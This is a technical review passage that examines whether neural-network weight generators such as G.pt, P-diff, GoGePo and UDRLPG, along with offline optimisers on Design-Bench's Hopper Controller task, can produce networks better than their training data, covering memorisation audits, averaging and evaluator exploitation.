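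The two tests also compare the distance to the nearest training checkpoint with different values. A generated MNIST network could be at a distance of 2.0 from its own run and 2.25 from the nearest training checkpoint. It would pass the test of Peebles and colleagues because 2.0 is smaller than 2.25, but it would look like a near-copy in the audit because 2.25 is well below the usual 3.64.

Even so, the results agree where they overlap. The audit covers only requests for a loss of 0 on MNIST, a region where G.pt's own test also points to memorisation in most runs. It does not cover the Cartpole model, the two CIFAR-10 models or the MNIST error model. To save computation, it compares outputs only with the final checkpoint of each run. Zeng's team argue that this hardly matters at a requested loss of 0, because those outputs should resemble finished networks, but a similar audit at higher requested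 losses would also need the earlier checkpoints.

### More data, and other ways to reduce copying

The 2026 version of *Generative Modeling of Weights* reports that Zeng's team later tested the effect of more data by training G.pt on 20.4 million MNIST checkpoints instead of 2.1 million. The average distance from a generated network to its nearest training checkpoint rose from 2.25 to 2.78. The distance between neighbouring training checkpoints fell from 3.64 to 2.70, because a larger collection is more crowded. The generated networks were then about as far from the training data as real ones, and the test score rose from −8.5 to 3.5. This supports the guess by Peebles and colleagues about MNIST. It also makes heavy copying less likely in the Cartpole and CIFAR-10 models, whose training collections were about five times the size of the original MNIST one.

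With enough data, G.pt seems able to avoid copying, but the new networks it generates are not necessarily better than the old ones. The CIFAR-10 model passed its memorisation test at every request, yet Peebles and colleagues still reported that their models struggled to reach losses and errors missing from the data. Copying may explain saturation on MNIST, while something else limits the other models.

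Other changes that increased novelty mostly reduced accuracy. When the auditors removed layers from G.pt, the average distance to the nearest training checkpoint rose to 3.70, slightly more than the distance between real networks, but accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 86.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation, gave a distance of 3.13 and an accuracy of 92.5% at its stronger setting. Shorter training and larger models changed little. An out-of-range request needs networks that perform better than those in the training data, and none of these changes favours better networks over merely different ones.

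More data did not reduce copying in every generator; Hyper-Representations copied just as much with 24,136 checkpoints as with 2,896. HyperDiffusion memorised even networks whose weights were random noise. Its outputs lay at an average distance of 0.8 from the nearest training example, while the examples were 16 apart. Random weights contain no pattern to learn, so the experiment shows that HyperDiffusion is large enough to store its whole training set. The 2026 abstract of *Generative Modeling of Weights* lists such oversized models as a likely cause of copying, along with limited data and too little use of the structure of weights.

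The size argument is weaker for G.pt. According to the audit, the MNIST model has 378 million parameters and its training data contain 81 million numbers, but that second figure counts only the final checkpoints. All 200 checkpoints from each of the 10,228 training runs add up to about 16 billion numbers, far too many for the model to store individually. G.pt could still have memorised the final checkpoints, which are the ones that matter when the requested loss is low. In a sample of 50,000 generated networks, 5,356 of the 10,228 final checkpoints were the nearest match to at least one generated network.

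### Why P-diff beats its training data

P-diff is the exception in the audit because its networks are more accurate than both the checkpoints it learned from and noisy copies with the same level of novelty. P-diff takes no requested value, so a request cannot have caused this improvement, even though it would look like successful extrapolation on a plot of achieved performance against the best in the data.

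The likely cause is averaging. Zeng's team found that P-diff's individual weights cluster around the mean of the training values. They then built two simple substitutes. One averages the weights of 16 randomly chosen training checkpoints. The other fits a normal distribution to each weight separately and draws from it. Both produced networks about as accurate and novel as P-diff's. In a repeat with classifiers of ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, P-diff again did no better than the substitutes.

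The average of several checkpoints can have a lower loss than any of them. Suppose a network has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 1)², and training oscillates around the minimum, leaving checkpoints at w = 0.9 and w = 1.1. Each checkpoint has a loss of 0.01, but their average, w = 1, has a loss of 0. A generator could not achieve that loss by copying a checkpoint, but it could by averaging the two, which requires no knowledge of how weights change as the loss falls.

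This works for P-diff because all 300 checkpoints come from the end of one run. The average distance between two of them is 6.9, compared with about 46 for classifiers that Zeng's team trained separately from scratch. The checkpoints surround one good solution, and their hidden units are in the same order. Averaging separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly, because unit 3 in one may compute what unit 7 computes in another.

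The same geometry explains P-diff's odd row in the distance table. Consecutive checkpoints are nearly identical, so each has a neighbour only 0.3 away. A point near the middle of the whole cloud is much further from every checkpoint, just as the centre of a ring is far from every point on it. P-diff's outputs therefore look novel, with an average distance of 5.4, although they stay inside a very small region.

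Suppose the best network in a collection has 5% error, a user requests 4%, and the generated network achieves 4.6%. That is better than any network in the collection, but an average of several good checkpoints from one run might also reach 4.6%. A fair test of the out-of-range request would therefore compare the generated network with such an average and with the same generator's output for an ordinary request of 5%. If all three have 4.6% error, the out-of-range request contributed nothing.

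### Generators of 2025 and 2026

Newer weight generators can produce much larger networks, but two prominent ones have no input for a desired loss or return. Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, generate complete image and language networks with up to about 100 million weights. They use flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns to move random noise towards the data in straight lines. For a noise vector x₀ and a stored network x₁, the position at time t is

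x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

and the model learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, from x_t and t. (In practice Gupta and colleagues also add a little noise to x_t.) To generate a network, the user starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. The main model receives nothing except the noisy weights and the time, so the user cannot request a score. In most of the experiments, it learns from 100 fully trained networks. Even if someone added a score as an input, these networks would probably offer little contrast between good and bad from which to learn a trend.

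Gupta and colleagues respond to the audit by training every network in their collection from its own random start, whereas P-diff used 300 neighbouring networks from one run. This makes the training data more varied but does not rule out copying. G.pt and Hyper-Representations were also trained on networks from separate runs, and the audit found their outputs too close to the training data. Varied outputs do not rule out copying either, since a generator that copied each of its 100 training networks in turn would also produce a varied set.

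They also make a more substantial change before training, rearranging the hidden units of each network to match a single reference network as closely as possible. Unit 3 should then do roughly the same job in every network, so blends of different networks are more likely to work. Gupta and colleagues found that this helps with very large networks and makes little difference for moderate-sized ones. When Zeng's team shuffled the units at random instead, HyperDiffusion failed to produce recognisable shapes.

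For the largest networks, DeepWeightFlow must in fact produce blends. Gupta and colleagues first compress the weights with principal component analysis, which describes each network by its position along the main directions in which the training networks differ. A hundred networks differ from their mean in at most 99 independent directions. Every network that comes back out of the compression therefore has the form

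θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a₁₀₀θ₁₀₀, with a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀₀ = 1

where θ₁ to θ₁₀₀ are the training networks. Some of the coefficients can be negative, so the result may lie outside the region that the training networks surround. It could also be better than all of them, as P-diff's blends were. But if a better network needs a change in some direction in which the 100 networks do not differ, this version of DeepWeightFlow cannot produce it.

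Gupta and colleagues claim that their generated networks perform competitively with those from other weight generators, including P-diff, and need no further training. But their generator could match the others without beating the best of its own 100 training networks. If it did beat them, a request for better performance would again not be the reason.

Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, instead let the user specify the task by giving the generator a summary of a small set of images, from which it produces weights for a classifier of such images. They say that the generated networks match or exceed conventionally trained ones on tasks like those in the training data. This is a stronger claim than the one for DeepWeightFlow, but exceeding a conventionally trained network is easier than exceeding the best network in a collection.

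Part of their theory suggests a possible way to go beyond the data. They show that if networks train by very small steps down the gradient of a loss L, the ideal direction for a flow model is −∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A generator that had learned this direction exactly for every θ could continue past the point where the recorded runs stopped, and the loss would keep falling until it reached a minimum. In practice, the model learns directions only from weights that the runs passed through. It would have to extrapolate beyond the end of those runs, so following the flow for longer has the same difficulty as requesting a lower loss.

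Saragih and colleagues also adjust their generator with a method called adjoint matching, which fine-tunes a flow or diffusion model to produce outputs with a higher reward. In its standard form, the method aims for the distribution

p_new(θ) ∝ p_old(θ) · exp(λ·r(θ))

where r is the reward and λ sets how strongly it counts. Suppose the reward is accuracy in percentage points, and a generator produces networks with 94% accuracy 99 times out of 100 and networks with 95% accuracy once. With λ = 5, each network at 95% gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over those at 94%, and its share rises from 1% to about 60%. Rare good networks become common. If some of them already beat the best training checkpoint, the generator will then beat it regularly.

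A generator asked for an out-of-range result has to infer from old examples what a better network would look like, whereas reward fine-tuning gives it new information about networks it produces itself. A gain from fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence that a generator can extrapolate from a requested number. Users of a fine-tuned generator also can't choose a level such as 96%, because the reward and λ determine the mixture they get.

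Saragih and colleagues place their work alongside D2NWG, a diffusion-based weight generator from 2025 that is also meant to handle new tasks with little or no training. Handling a new task is a different kind of extrapolation from achieving a better score, because a generator could produce a good classifier for an unfamiliar set of images without ever producing one better than the best in its training data.

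The general formula in the position paper by Wang, Wang and Wang, p(W | A, C, R), lets a user request both a task, through C, and a quality of result, through R. In DeepWeightFlow's main model, the training data determine both, and the generator of Saragih and colleagues lets the user set only C. Neither model can accept an out-of-range request without a new input for R.

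## GoGePo and UDRLPG, hypernetworks told what return a policy should reach

GoGePo ("goal-conditioned generators of deep policies") and its successor UDRLPG ("upside down reinforcement learning with policy generators"), both from a research group in Lugano, Switzerland, are hypernetworks that take a desired return and output the weights of a policy meant to reach it. Unlike G.pt, they learn in a loop, starting from useless policies and adding each newly tested policy to the data with its true return. Faccio and colleagues found it useful to request slightly more than the best return so far, so requests beyond the range of the data are a routine part of training GoGePo.

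The policies control simple simulated machines. In Swimmer, a jointed chain has to swim forward, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. In InvertedPendulum, a cart has to balance a pole, and in MountainCarContinuous, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each policy in GoGePo has two hidden layers of 256 units. For Hopper, that makes about 70,000 weights, almost nine times as many as in the MNIST networks that G.pt generates.

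### One round of GoGePo

GoGePo consists of a generator G and a learned evaluator V. G turns a requested return c into weights, θ = G(c). V predicts the return of a policy, but it never reads the weights directly. It holds a small set of probing states s₁ to s_K, which are artificial inputs in the same format as the machine's sensor readings. The policy π_θ responds to each of them with an action, and a second network U turns all the actions into one prediction:

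V(θ) = U(π_θ(s₁), …, π_θ(s_K))

Training adjusts the probing states together with U, and this favours states in which good and bad policies act differently. Two policies that differ only in the order of their hidden units give the same actions, so they get the same prediction.

G produces the weights in square blocks. One small network generates every block of the hidden layers, and its input is a learned code for the block's position followed by the requested return as a plain number. (The layers that connect to the sensors and the motors have small networks of their own.)

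Here is one round on Swimmer, with invented figures. The best return so far is 200.

1. The program requests a return of 220. G outputs weights, and the program adds random noise to them for exploration.
2. The policy runs for one episode and collects a return of 150. The program stores its weights with that return.
3. The program trains V to lower the average of (r − V(θ))² over stored policies, where r is the return a policy really had. If V had predicted 215 for the new policy, this step pulls the prediction towards 150.
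4. The program trains G, with V held fixed, to lower the average of (r − V(G(r)))² over the returns r in the collection.
5. The best return is still 200, so the next request is again 220.

The fourth step compares returns, not weights, so G can produce any one of the many policies with a predicted return of 150 and is not pushed towards their average. GoGePo uses the stored weights only to train V, which is why Faccio and colleagues say that it uses no hindsight learning. They add that they have not analysed whether the loop converges.

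The fourth step doesn't use the request for 220, because r includes only returns that some policy has actually had. Until a policy reaches 220, G's output for that request is extrapolated from returns of 200 and below.

### Twenty more than the best so far

The algorithm leaves the choice of the next request open. Faccio and colleagues warn that requesting returns far above those in the data produces untrustworthy policies, so they keep requests close to the best return so far. Requesting 20 more than the best return worked slightly better than requesting exactly the best return. They conclude that GoGePo succeeds partly by generalising over requested returns and not only through random exploration.

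Testing a loop requires this kind of comparison, in which the two sets of runs differ only in whether the requests exceed the best return so far. It gives some evidence that a modest out-of-range request can help. But the runs without such requests did almost as well, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, most likely the added noise.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the "best return so far" comes from a single episode, and some episodes are lucky. If the best stored policy averages 280 but one policy happened to collect 300 in its only episode, a request for 300 already exceeds every stored policy's average. Both rules then make out-of-range requests and differ only in how far they go. The extra 20 may also just correct a tendency to fall short of the requested return, as may have happened with G.pt.

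Twenty points is about 6% of the final return on Swimmer but less than 1% on Hopper. On InvertedPendulum, where the highest possible return is 1,000, the rule would eventually set a target of 1,020. On MountainCarContinuous, the car gets 100 for reaching the top, minus a penalty for effort, so a policy with a return of 90 would lead to a target of 110. No policy can reach either target. Even so, GoGePo quickly found optimal policies on both tasks. If it used the rule on these tasks, impossible targets of this size did little harm.

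GoGePo requested policies with a return 20 above the best so far. On Swimmer, they must have fallen short of that request by 19 points or more on average. The published curves don't show this directly, but it can be estimated from the length of the runs and their final return. The training runs lasted 3 million time steps and a Swimmer episode takes 1,000, so each run tested about 3,000 policies. The final return averaged 334, which 17 successful requests would have reached from a start of about zero. Spread over the whole run, the best return rose by only about 0.1 per round. Even if GoGePo had reached its final level in the first tenth of the run, the gain would have been about 1 per round.

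On Hopper the final return averaged 2,589. For both tasks, the most informative comparison is with augmented random search (ARS), which tries random changes to a policy's weights and moves the weights in the directions that raise the return, without a requested return. Faccio and colleagues found that GoGePo learned faster than ARS on Swimmer and Hopper but ended at about the same level. So the requests may have sped up learning, but these results don't suggest that they led to policies a search without requests could not find.

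The 2023 version of the paper adds comparisons with two widely used reinforcement learning methods, SAC and TD3. Both beat GoGePo on Hopper, but GoGePo beat both on MountainCarContinuous, where they never explored enough to find the solution. GoGePo always outperformed the original form of upside-down reinforcement learning, in which a single policy takes the desired return as an input.

### Achieved against requested return

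After training, Faccio and colleagues asked the generators for policies with a range of returns and ran each policy for ten episodes. They plotted the average return against the requested return for five independent training runs per task. On Swimmer and Hopper, the points lie fairly close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. So one trained generator can produce poor, mediocre and good policies on request, whereas most reinforcement learning methods produce only the best policy they can find.

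On InvertedPendulum and MountainCarContinuous, the plots look more like a step: the policies switch from bad to good at some requested value, with little in between. This is largely due to the tasks. A car that never reaches the top gets a return of zero or less, and one that does gets a return not far below 100, so hardly any policy has a return of 50. A return of 500 on InvertedPendulum would require a policy that balances the pole for half the episode and then drops it, which is harder to arrange than balancing it throughout.

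A step of this kind could make an out-of-range request look far more successful than it is. Suppose the best pendulum policy so far has a return of 200, and a request for 220 produces one with a return of 1,000. A small change in the weights would have carried the policy across a threshold, and the generator would have missed its target by 780.

The plots show little about requests beyond the training range. In a related figure, the requests run from the lowest to the highest return possible in each environment, and by the end of training the stored policies cover most of that span. The axis labels for Swimmer stop at 300, which is below the average final return of 334. Faccio and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that the method can generate policies with "any desired return". In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with General Evaluators and Generators of Policies*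 (2024), Faccio claims only that one generator can produce policies with any desired return "observed during training". The plots support this narrower claim, at least for Swimmer and Hopper.

### How a policy can satisfy the evaluator and fail in the environment

GoGePo trains G only on returns that policies have already reached. One could also train it on a higher return, such as 500 for Swimmer when the best so far is 334. The loss would be (500 − V(G(500)))², and training would change G until V predicted 500. This requires no episodes, so the loss can fall to zero without the policy ever being run in Swimmer.

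G could get a prediction of 500 by outputting a policy that really swims that fast, or by outputting one whose actions in the probing states make U's prediction too high. U was trained on no policies with a return of 500, so its training data doesn't determine what the actions of such a policy look like. Many different sets of actions may give a prediction of 500, but probably only a few of them belong to fast swimmers, and gradient descent isn't biased towards those few. Kumar and Levine warn of the same weakness in optimisers that maximise a learned score.

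V gives two policies the same prediction if they take the same actions in all K probing states, however differently they act elsewhere. Training G makes this problem worse, because the gradient passes through the probing actions and is zero for any change in the weights that leaves those actions unchanged. A policy could improve in every probing state and get worse in the states that occur in a real episode.

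Faccio calls using the same probing states to evaluate many different policies a crucial drawback, since each policy may need different states to be evaluated accurately. He describes an alternative that generates probing states one after another to suit the policy being evaluated, but he had not tried it on reinforcement learning tasks when he wrote the thesis. The probing states would then no longer be fixed, but a generator trained against this evaluator could still learn to produce policies that it overrates.

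With probing states, a change in the weights can raise the evaluator's prediction only if it alters what the policy does in at least one situation. An evaluator that takes the weights directly as input might also give a higher prediction after a change that has no effect on behaviour, such as a reordering of the hidden units.

The loop also helps protect against policies that V overrates. If G produces a policy with a predicted return of 220 and a true return of 30, the program runs it, stores it under 30 and trains V on it, which makes V less likely to overrate similar policies. The learning rates, which set the size of each training step, may help too. Faccio and colleagues use 0.005 for V and 0.000002 for G, so training can correct an error in V much faster than it can shift G toward exploiting that error. This is an inference, and the paper doesn't give it as the reason for these settings.

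Measuring G's exploitation of V directly would require comparing the requested return, V's prediction for the generated policy and the return the policy actually achieves. If V's prediction matches the request but the achieved return is much lower, G is exploiting errors in V. Neither version of the GoGePo paper reports V's predictions alongside the true returns of the generated policies. The plots do show requested and achieved returns, which mostly agree on Swimmer and Hopper, so exploitation can't be severe inside the training range on those tasks. There is no comparable evidence for requests above that range. Where the pendulum policies miss their targets, the plots don't show whether V's prediction was wrong or whether it was correct and G failed to produce a policy whose predicted return matched the request.

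Some of Faccio's other experiments suggest that a learned evaluator can be accurate slightly beyond its data. He improved policies directly by following the gradient of V's predictions, without training a generator, and reports that V could combine the behaviour of many bad policies into a better one. The method was competitive with evolutionary search and with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method. It should have failed if V's predictions had been worthless for policies better than those already tested. But this was a much easier case than a single request for a return of 500, because the improved policies differed only slightly from tested ones and the program soon tested them as well.

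### The survival bonus in Hopper

A correctly measured high return can also come from behaviour that nobody wanted. In the standard version of Hopper, the robot earns reward for moving forward, plus a survival bonus of 1 per time step until it falls. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still throughout gets a return of about 1,000. One that tries to hop and falls after 100 steps gets about 100 from the bonus and a little more for the distance.

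Faccio and colleagues removed the bonus during training, as in ARS. They explain that with the bonus, methods that search over a policy's weights get stuck on policies that stay alive without moving. Most small changes to such a policy make the robot fall sooner, which lowers the return, although a much larger change would make it hop and earn a far higher return.

Asking a weight generator for a return of 1,000 therefore doesn't specify hopping. With the bonus, a robot might reach that return by standing still for 1,000 steps or by hopping well for 400. If the stored policies with the highest returns all stand still, a generator asked for 1,020 extrapolates from those, and most likely produces a policy that stands still and perhaps leans forward a little. Without the bonus, standing still has a return of about zero, so it no longer ranks as progress toward hopping.

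The change works because people knew which behaviour they wanted and could see that the robot wasn't moving. It also makes results harder to compare between papers. According to Faccio and colleagues, a return of 2,000 without the bonus is equivalent to about 3,000 with it. Their plot of achieved against requested return leaves the bonus out, but the final return of 2,589 probably includes it, because that figure would otherwise be well above the top of the plot.

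### UDRLPG, a generator without an evaluator

UDRLPG, by Di Ventura and colleagues, removes V and uses hindsight labelling and the squared-error loss from the first section. It starts with a collection of random policies, then alternates between training the generator on the collection and testing new policies with added noise.

UDRLPG has no evaluator, so its generator can't drift towards policies that only have a high predicted return. It learns only from policies that have actually run in the environment. But it does have the averaging problem that GoGePo's fourth step avoids.

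Di Ventura and colleagues report that this rarely caused trouble. They suggest that the generator's starting weights and the first policies in the collection commit it to one arrangement of the hidden units, which it then learns to vary. This is plausible because, after the random start, every stored policy is an output of the same generator plus noise. Unit 3 in one policy is then likely to do the same job as unit 3 in another, so an average of the two can still work. The checkpoints used to train P-diff had the same advantage, unlike those used to train G.pt.

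The other difficulty is that bad policies are much more common than good ones. If 2,900 of 3,000 stored policies have returns below 100, only about 3% of randomly sampled training examples will be good policies. UDRLPG sorts the policies into buckets by return, then samples a bucket first and a policy from it second. With ten equally likely buckets, the best one supplies a tenth of the training examples even if it holds only five policies. UDRLPG can also give some buckets more weight. Di Ventura and colleagues compared four ways to sample and found that combining buckets with weights was crucial for stable training. GoGePo handles the same problem more simply, by sampling recent policies more often.

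This sampling matters for out-of-range requests because what the generator does just past the best return in its training data depends mostly on the few examples just below it. If those are rare in training, the generator may fit them badly, and any trend it extends from them will be wrong.

The two methods perform about equally well. Over 20 runs on each task, UDRLPG reached the maximum of 1,000 on InvertedPendulum, though more slowly than GoGePo. On Swimmer it reached 300, compared with 320 for GoGePo, and was still improving when training ended. Both had a final return of 2,070 on Hopper. That is well below the 2,589 in the GoGePo paper, but this comparison used a newer version of the simulator, and the two papers may treat the survival bonus differently. UDRLPG's final returns varied more from run to run on InvertedPendulum and Swimmer. An evaluator therefore seems to make training steadier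 but not to be necessary for high returns.

### "Unseen returns zero-shot"

Di Ventura and colleagues write in the UDRLPG abstract that a trained generator can create policies that achieve "unseen returns zero-shot", meaning without further training. "Unseen" could refer to returns above the best in the collection of stored policies, or to returns that fall between stored ones. A collection of a few thousand policies almost certainly contains none with a return of exactly 217.3, so a request for 217.3 is unseen even if there are stored policies at 216 and 218.

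As evidence, the UDRLPG paper plots achieved against requested return, with ten episodes per policy and averages over five training runs. It describes the plot as showing that UDRLPG can produce policies across the return spectrum, with achieved returns close to the requested ones. That would be good coverage of a range, but neither the text nor the caption gives the best return in the collection, so readers can't tell from the plot whether any request exceeded it.

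Averaging across runs makes this even harder. Suppose the best stored return on Swimmer is 340 in one run and 260 in another. A request for 300 is within the first generator's range but well above the second's, and the plot shows only the mean of the two results.

The gap reading is therefore much more likely. Even so, the plot is a weak test, because the collection contains policies with returns close to 217.3. A stricter test would remove every policy with a return between 150 and 250 before the final training and then request 200. The paper describes no such experiment. The claim remains unproven for returns above the best one in the collection. The code is public, so anyone could test this by training a generator, stopping the loop, looking up the best return in that run's collection and requesting a series of higher values.

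### Straight lines in weight space

What such a test would find is a matter of inference, but the design of the GoGePo generator allows a fairly specific guess. The small network inside it uses ReLU units and receives the requested return c as a plain number, so its output consists of straight pieces, the last of which continues indefinitely. On each piece, every weight of the policy has the form

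θᵢ(c) = aᵢ + bᵢ·c

If the piece that contains the best return c* extends at least 20 points further, then requesting 20 more gives

G(c* + 20) = G(c*) + 20·b

where b is the list of all the slopes bᵢ. The extra 20 thus moves the policy a short way in the direction in which weights change as returns rise near the top of the range. In a loop, that direction has a useful meaning. Policies with a return of 300 are mostly modified versions of earlier ones with 280, so b points roughly where the search has recently been making progress. Continuing in that direction is a reasonable bet. G.pt's collection probably offers no such direction.

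A small push like this can matter even when the program also adds much larger noise to each weight. Suppose a policy has 70,000 weights, and the higher request changes each by 0.001 while the noise changes each by about 0.1. The request moves the policy 0.001 × √70,000, or about 0.26, entirely along b. The noise moves it about 26, but in a random direction, so it typically moves the policy only 0.1 along b, and half the time backwards. If moving along b does improve the policy, the request contributes more to that improvement than the noise does. This could explain the slight advantage of the +20 rule.

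When the requested return c is far above the range, the terms bᵢ·c outweigh the constants aᵢ, and nearly all the policy's weights grow in proportion to c. GoGePo's policies use tanh hidden units, which level off at −1 and 1 for large inputs. With huge weights, almost every unit would output roughly −1 or 1, and the policy would drive each motor at full force in one direction or the other. Doubling the request would then change almost nothing, so the plot of achieved against requested return would flatten out. This would look like saturation, but the plateau could be far below the best return in the data.

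### Why the loop gets further than one request

Linear extrapolation is accurate close to the training data but not far beyond it. Suppose the correct value of some weight for a policy with return c is 0.01·(c/100)², and the data end at c = 100, where the weight is 0.01 and rises by 0.0002 per point of return. Extending a straight line from there gives 0.0140 for a request of 120, where the correct value is 0.0144. For a request of 300, ten times as far beyond the data, the line gives 0.05 instead of 0.09, an error a hundred times as large.

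A loop can raise the requested return from 100 to 300 in small steps. Once a policy has reached 120, training can correct both the weight and the slope before the next request, for 140. Repeating a request for 300 with a frozen generator would not help, because the data would still end at 100.

The loop can also improve even if nearly every round fails. The program keeps the old policies when a new one turns out badly, so the best return in the collection never falls. If, for example, only 2% of the generated policies on Swimmer beat the best so far, by 5.5 points on average, 3,000 rounds would produce 60 improvements and a total gain of 330, about the level that GoGePo reached. A user who made only one of those requests would have a 98% chance of getting nothing better than the collection already contained.

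The returns of 334 and 2,589 are thus consistent with a generator that is rather bad at meeting out-of-range requests. The Hopper Controller benchmark has no such loop, and the task is to produce better policy weights from a fixed dataset.

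## The Hopper Controller benchmark, where policy weights must beat a fixed dataset

Hopper Controller is one of eight tasks in *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a public test suite for methods that try to improve on a fixed set of examples. The task provides 3,200 lists of weights for a policy that controls the Hopper robot, each with its return. A method has to produce weights with a higher return using only this data. It can't run anything in the simulator until its final candidates are ready, so it can't build up a better dataset round by round as GoGePo does.

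Hopper Controller's training set includes all the known designs, so beating it is harder than in most of the other tasks, where the best ones are withheld. In a task on short DNA sequences, for example, the training set is the lower-scoring half of all possible sequences. Any sequence outside it scores at least as high as the best one inside, so a method can succeed just by producing a new sequence.

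### The 3,200 policies

Trabucco and colleagues trained a policy 32 times with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each run lasted a million time steps, and they saved the weights every 10,000 steps, for 100 checkpoints per run. The policy network takes in 11 sensor readings, has two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and outputs three motor commands. Its weights and biases make up 5,123 of the 5,126 numbers in each checkpoint. The other three are probably PPO's settings for how much randomness to add to each command.

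Each label is the return from a single episode of at most 1,000 steps. The final test of a candidate is also a single episode, so luck affects both the labels and the candidate's score.

Trabucco and colleagues argue that a method can be expected to beat the best example in its dataset without further tests when the score is a sum of independent parts. For example, if the score is −a² − b² and the dataset contains the points (0, 3) and (3, 0), both points score −9. A method that learns the score's structure can combine the zero from each into (0, 0), which scores 0.

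Policy weights are probably hard to combine into better ones. The 32 runs started from different random weights, and parts of separately trained networks rarely work together. Combining checkpoints from the same run is more promising, but each run has only 100 of them.

### Climbing a learned evaluator

The most direct method trains an evaluator f̂ to predict the return from the weights x, then changes the weights in whatever direction raises the prediction:

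x_{t+1} = x_t + η·∇f̂(x_t)

where η is the step size. The simplest version in Design-Bench takes 200 such steps from each of the 128 stored networks with the highest returns. GoGePo's evaluator judges a policy by its actions, but this one sees only the raw weights. With 5,126 directions to move in and only 3,200 examples to learn from, it is likely to have many false peaks.

Conservative Objective Models, or COMs, try to remove these false peaks in advance. The same four researchers introduced the method in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021). During training, the program takes stored networks and climbs 50 steps from each on the current evaluator. The networks x′ at the end of these climbs are the ones most likely to have inflated predictions. The evaluator then trains on the loss

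L = ½·E[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α·(E[f̂(x′)] − E[f̂(x)])

where x is a stored network and y its return. The first term fits the stored returns. The second lowers the predictions for the climbed networks and raises those for the stored ones.

Suppose the evaluator predicts a return of 1,300 for a stored network and 2,500 for the network reached from it by 50 steps of gradient ascent. Training lowers the second prediction, even though that network is untested and might really be that good. The program adjusts α so that, on average, predictions for networks reached by gradient ascent exceed those for stored ones by at most half a standard deviation of the returns. If α were too large, predictions outside the dataset would be too low for the search to leave it.

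After training, the search starts from the best networks in the dataset and again takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where the evaluator has been corrected. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and some smoothness assumptions, the evaluator's predictions for the networks found by the search are on average no higher than their true values. The proof doesn't guarantee that these networks are better than those in the dataset.

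COMs don't use a target return. They search for weights with 50 steps of gradient ascent, so a good result would show that better weights can be found from this dataset, but not that asking for a particular return is a way to find them.

### Requesting a score from an inverse model

Model inversion networks (MINs), the method of Kumar and Levine, do take a requested score. A generator G turns a score y and random noise z into weights, and a separately trained evaluator f̂ helps to choose the request. The program looks for the y and z that solve

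maximise f̂(G(y, z)), subject to |y − f̂(G(y, z))| ≤ ε₁ and log p₀(z) > ε₂

where p₀ is the distribution of the noise during training. With invented numbers, suppose the best stored return is 1,360 and ε₁ is 100. A request for 1,400 gives weights with a predicted return of 1,380, and a request for 1,600 gives 1,540. Both pass the first condition. A request for 2,000 gives a prediction of only 1,100, so the program rejects it as too far from the data. Of these three, it would choose 1,600. The second condition rules out very unusual noise, which might otherwise offer another way to fool the evaluator.

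The search covers one score and a fairly short list of noise values instead of all 5,126 weights, so it has fewer opportunities to exploit the evaluator's errors. Kumar and Levine found that this worked substantially better than maximizing an evaluator's score alone, though their experiments did not include this benchmark.

They also make high scores count for more in training. As in UDRLPG, the program sorts the examples into bins by score. It gives each bin a share of the training proportional to

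N / (N + K) · g(y)

where N is the number of examples in the bin, K is a constant and g grows exponentially with the score. The first factor stops a nearly empty bin from dominating. Take K = 20, a top bin with 6 networks and a middle bin with 1,000. Their factors are 0.23 and 0.98, so each network in the top bin counts about 39 times as much as one in the middle, even before g adds to the difference. This is sensible if the top labels are right. But it also means that a handful of labels largely determine what the generator produces for a high request.

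### The published scores

Each method submits 128 candidates, the simulator tests them all, and the main result is the best of the 128, averaged over eight trials. Design-Bench rescales returns so that the worst stored network has a score of 0 and the best has 1. The stored returns run from 88 to 1,362, which allows a conversion back:

| Method | Best of 128 | As a return | Median of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
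| Best stored network | 1.00 | 1,362 | – |
| COMs | 2.06 | 2,707 | 0.38 |
| Gradient ascent, mean of five evaluators | 1.59 | 2,108 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent, lowest of five evaluators | 1.39 | 1,860 | 0.22 |
| Gradient ascent, one evaluator | 1.04 | 1,406 | 0.09 |
| CMA-ES | 0.60 | 857 | −0.03 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.55 | 788 | 0.34 |
| MINs | 0.42 | 628 | 0.35 |
| CbAS | 0.14 | 268 | 0.02 |
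| Autofocused CbAS | 0.14 | 262 | 0.02 |
| REINFORCE | −0.02 | 62 | −0.06 |

(CMA-ES, Bayesian optimisation and REINFORCE are older search methods, here run against a learned evaluator. The two versions of CbAS repeatedly refit a generative model towards designs with high predicted scores.)

MINs are the only method in the table that generates designs for a requested score, and their best network had less than half the return of the best stored one. The tables don't give the requested values, but if the request was near 1,362, the generator missed it by more than 700. Careless use probably doesn't explain this, because Kumar and Levine also co-wrote Design-Bench. Mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same output whatever the noise, may be a better explanation. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* describes MINs as prone to it, and it would fit the small gap between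 their median and best networks. Trabucco and colleagues also warn that generators of this kind are unstable to train, and recommend checking whether the output depends on the requested score at all.

The best of 128 candidates from COMs appears to double the best stored return. At 2,707, it would also be slightly ahead of the 2,589 that GoGePo reached on Hopper with a loop of thousands of tests. The median COMs network scores 0.38 on the rescaled range. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) splits the dataset in half at a return of 434.5, or 0.27 on that range, so the median COMs network is a little better than the median stored network and far worse than the best one. The same is true of MINs.

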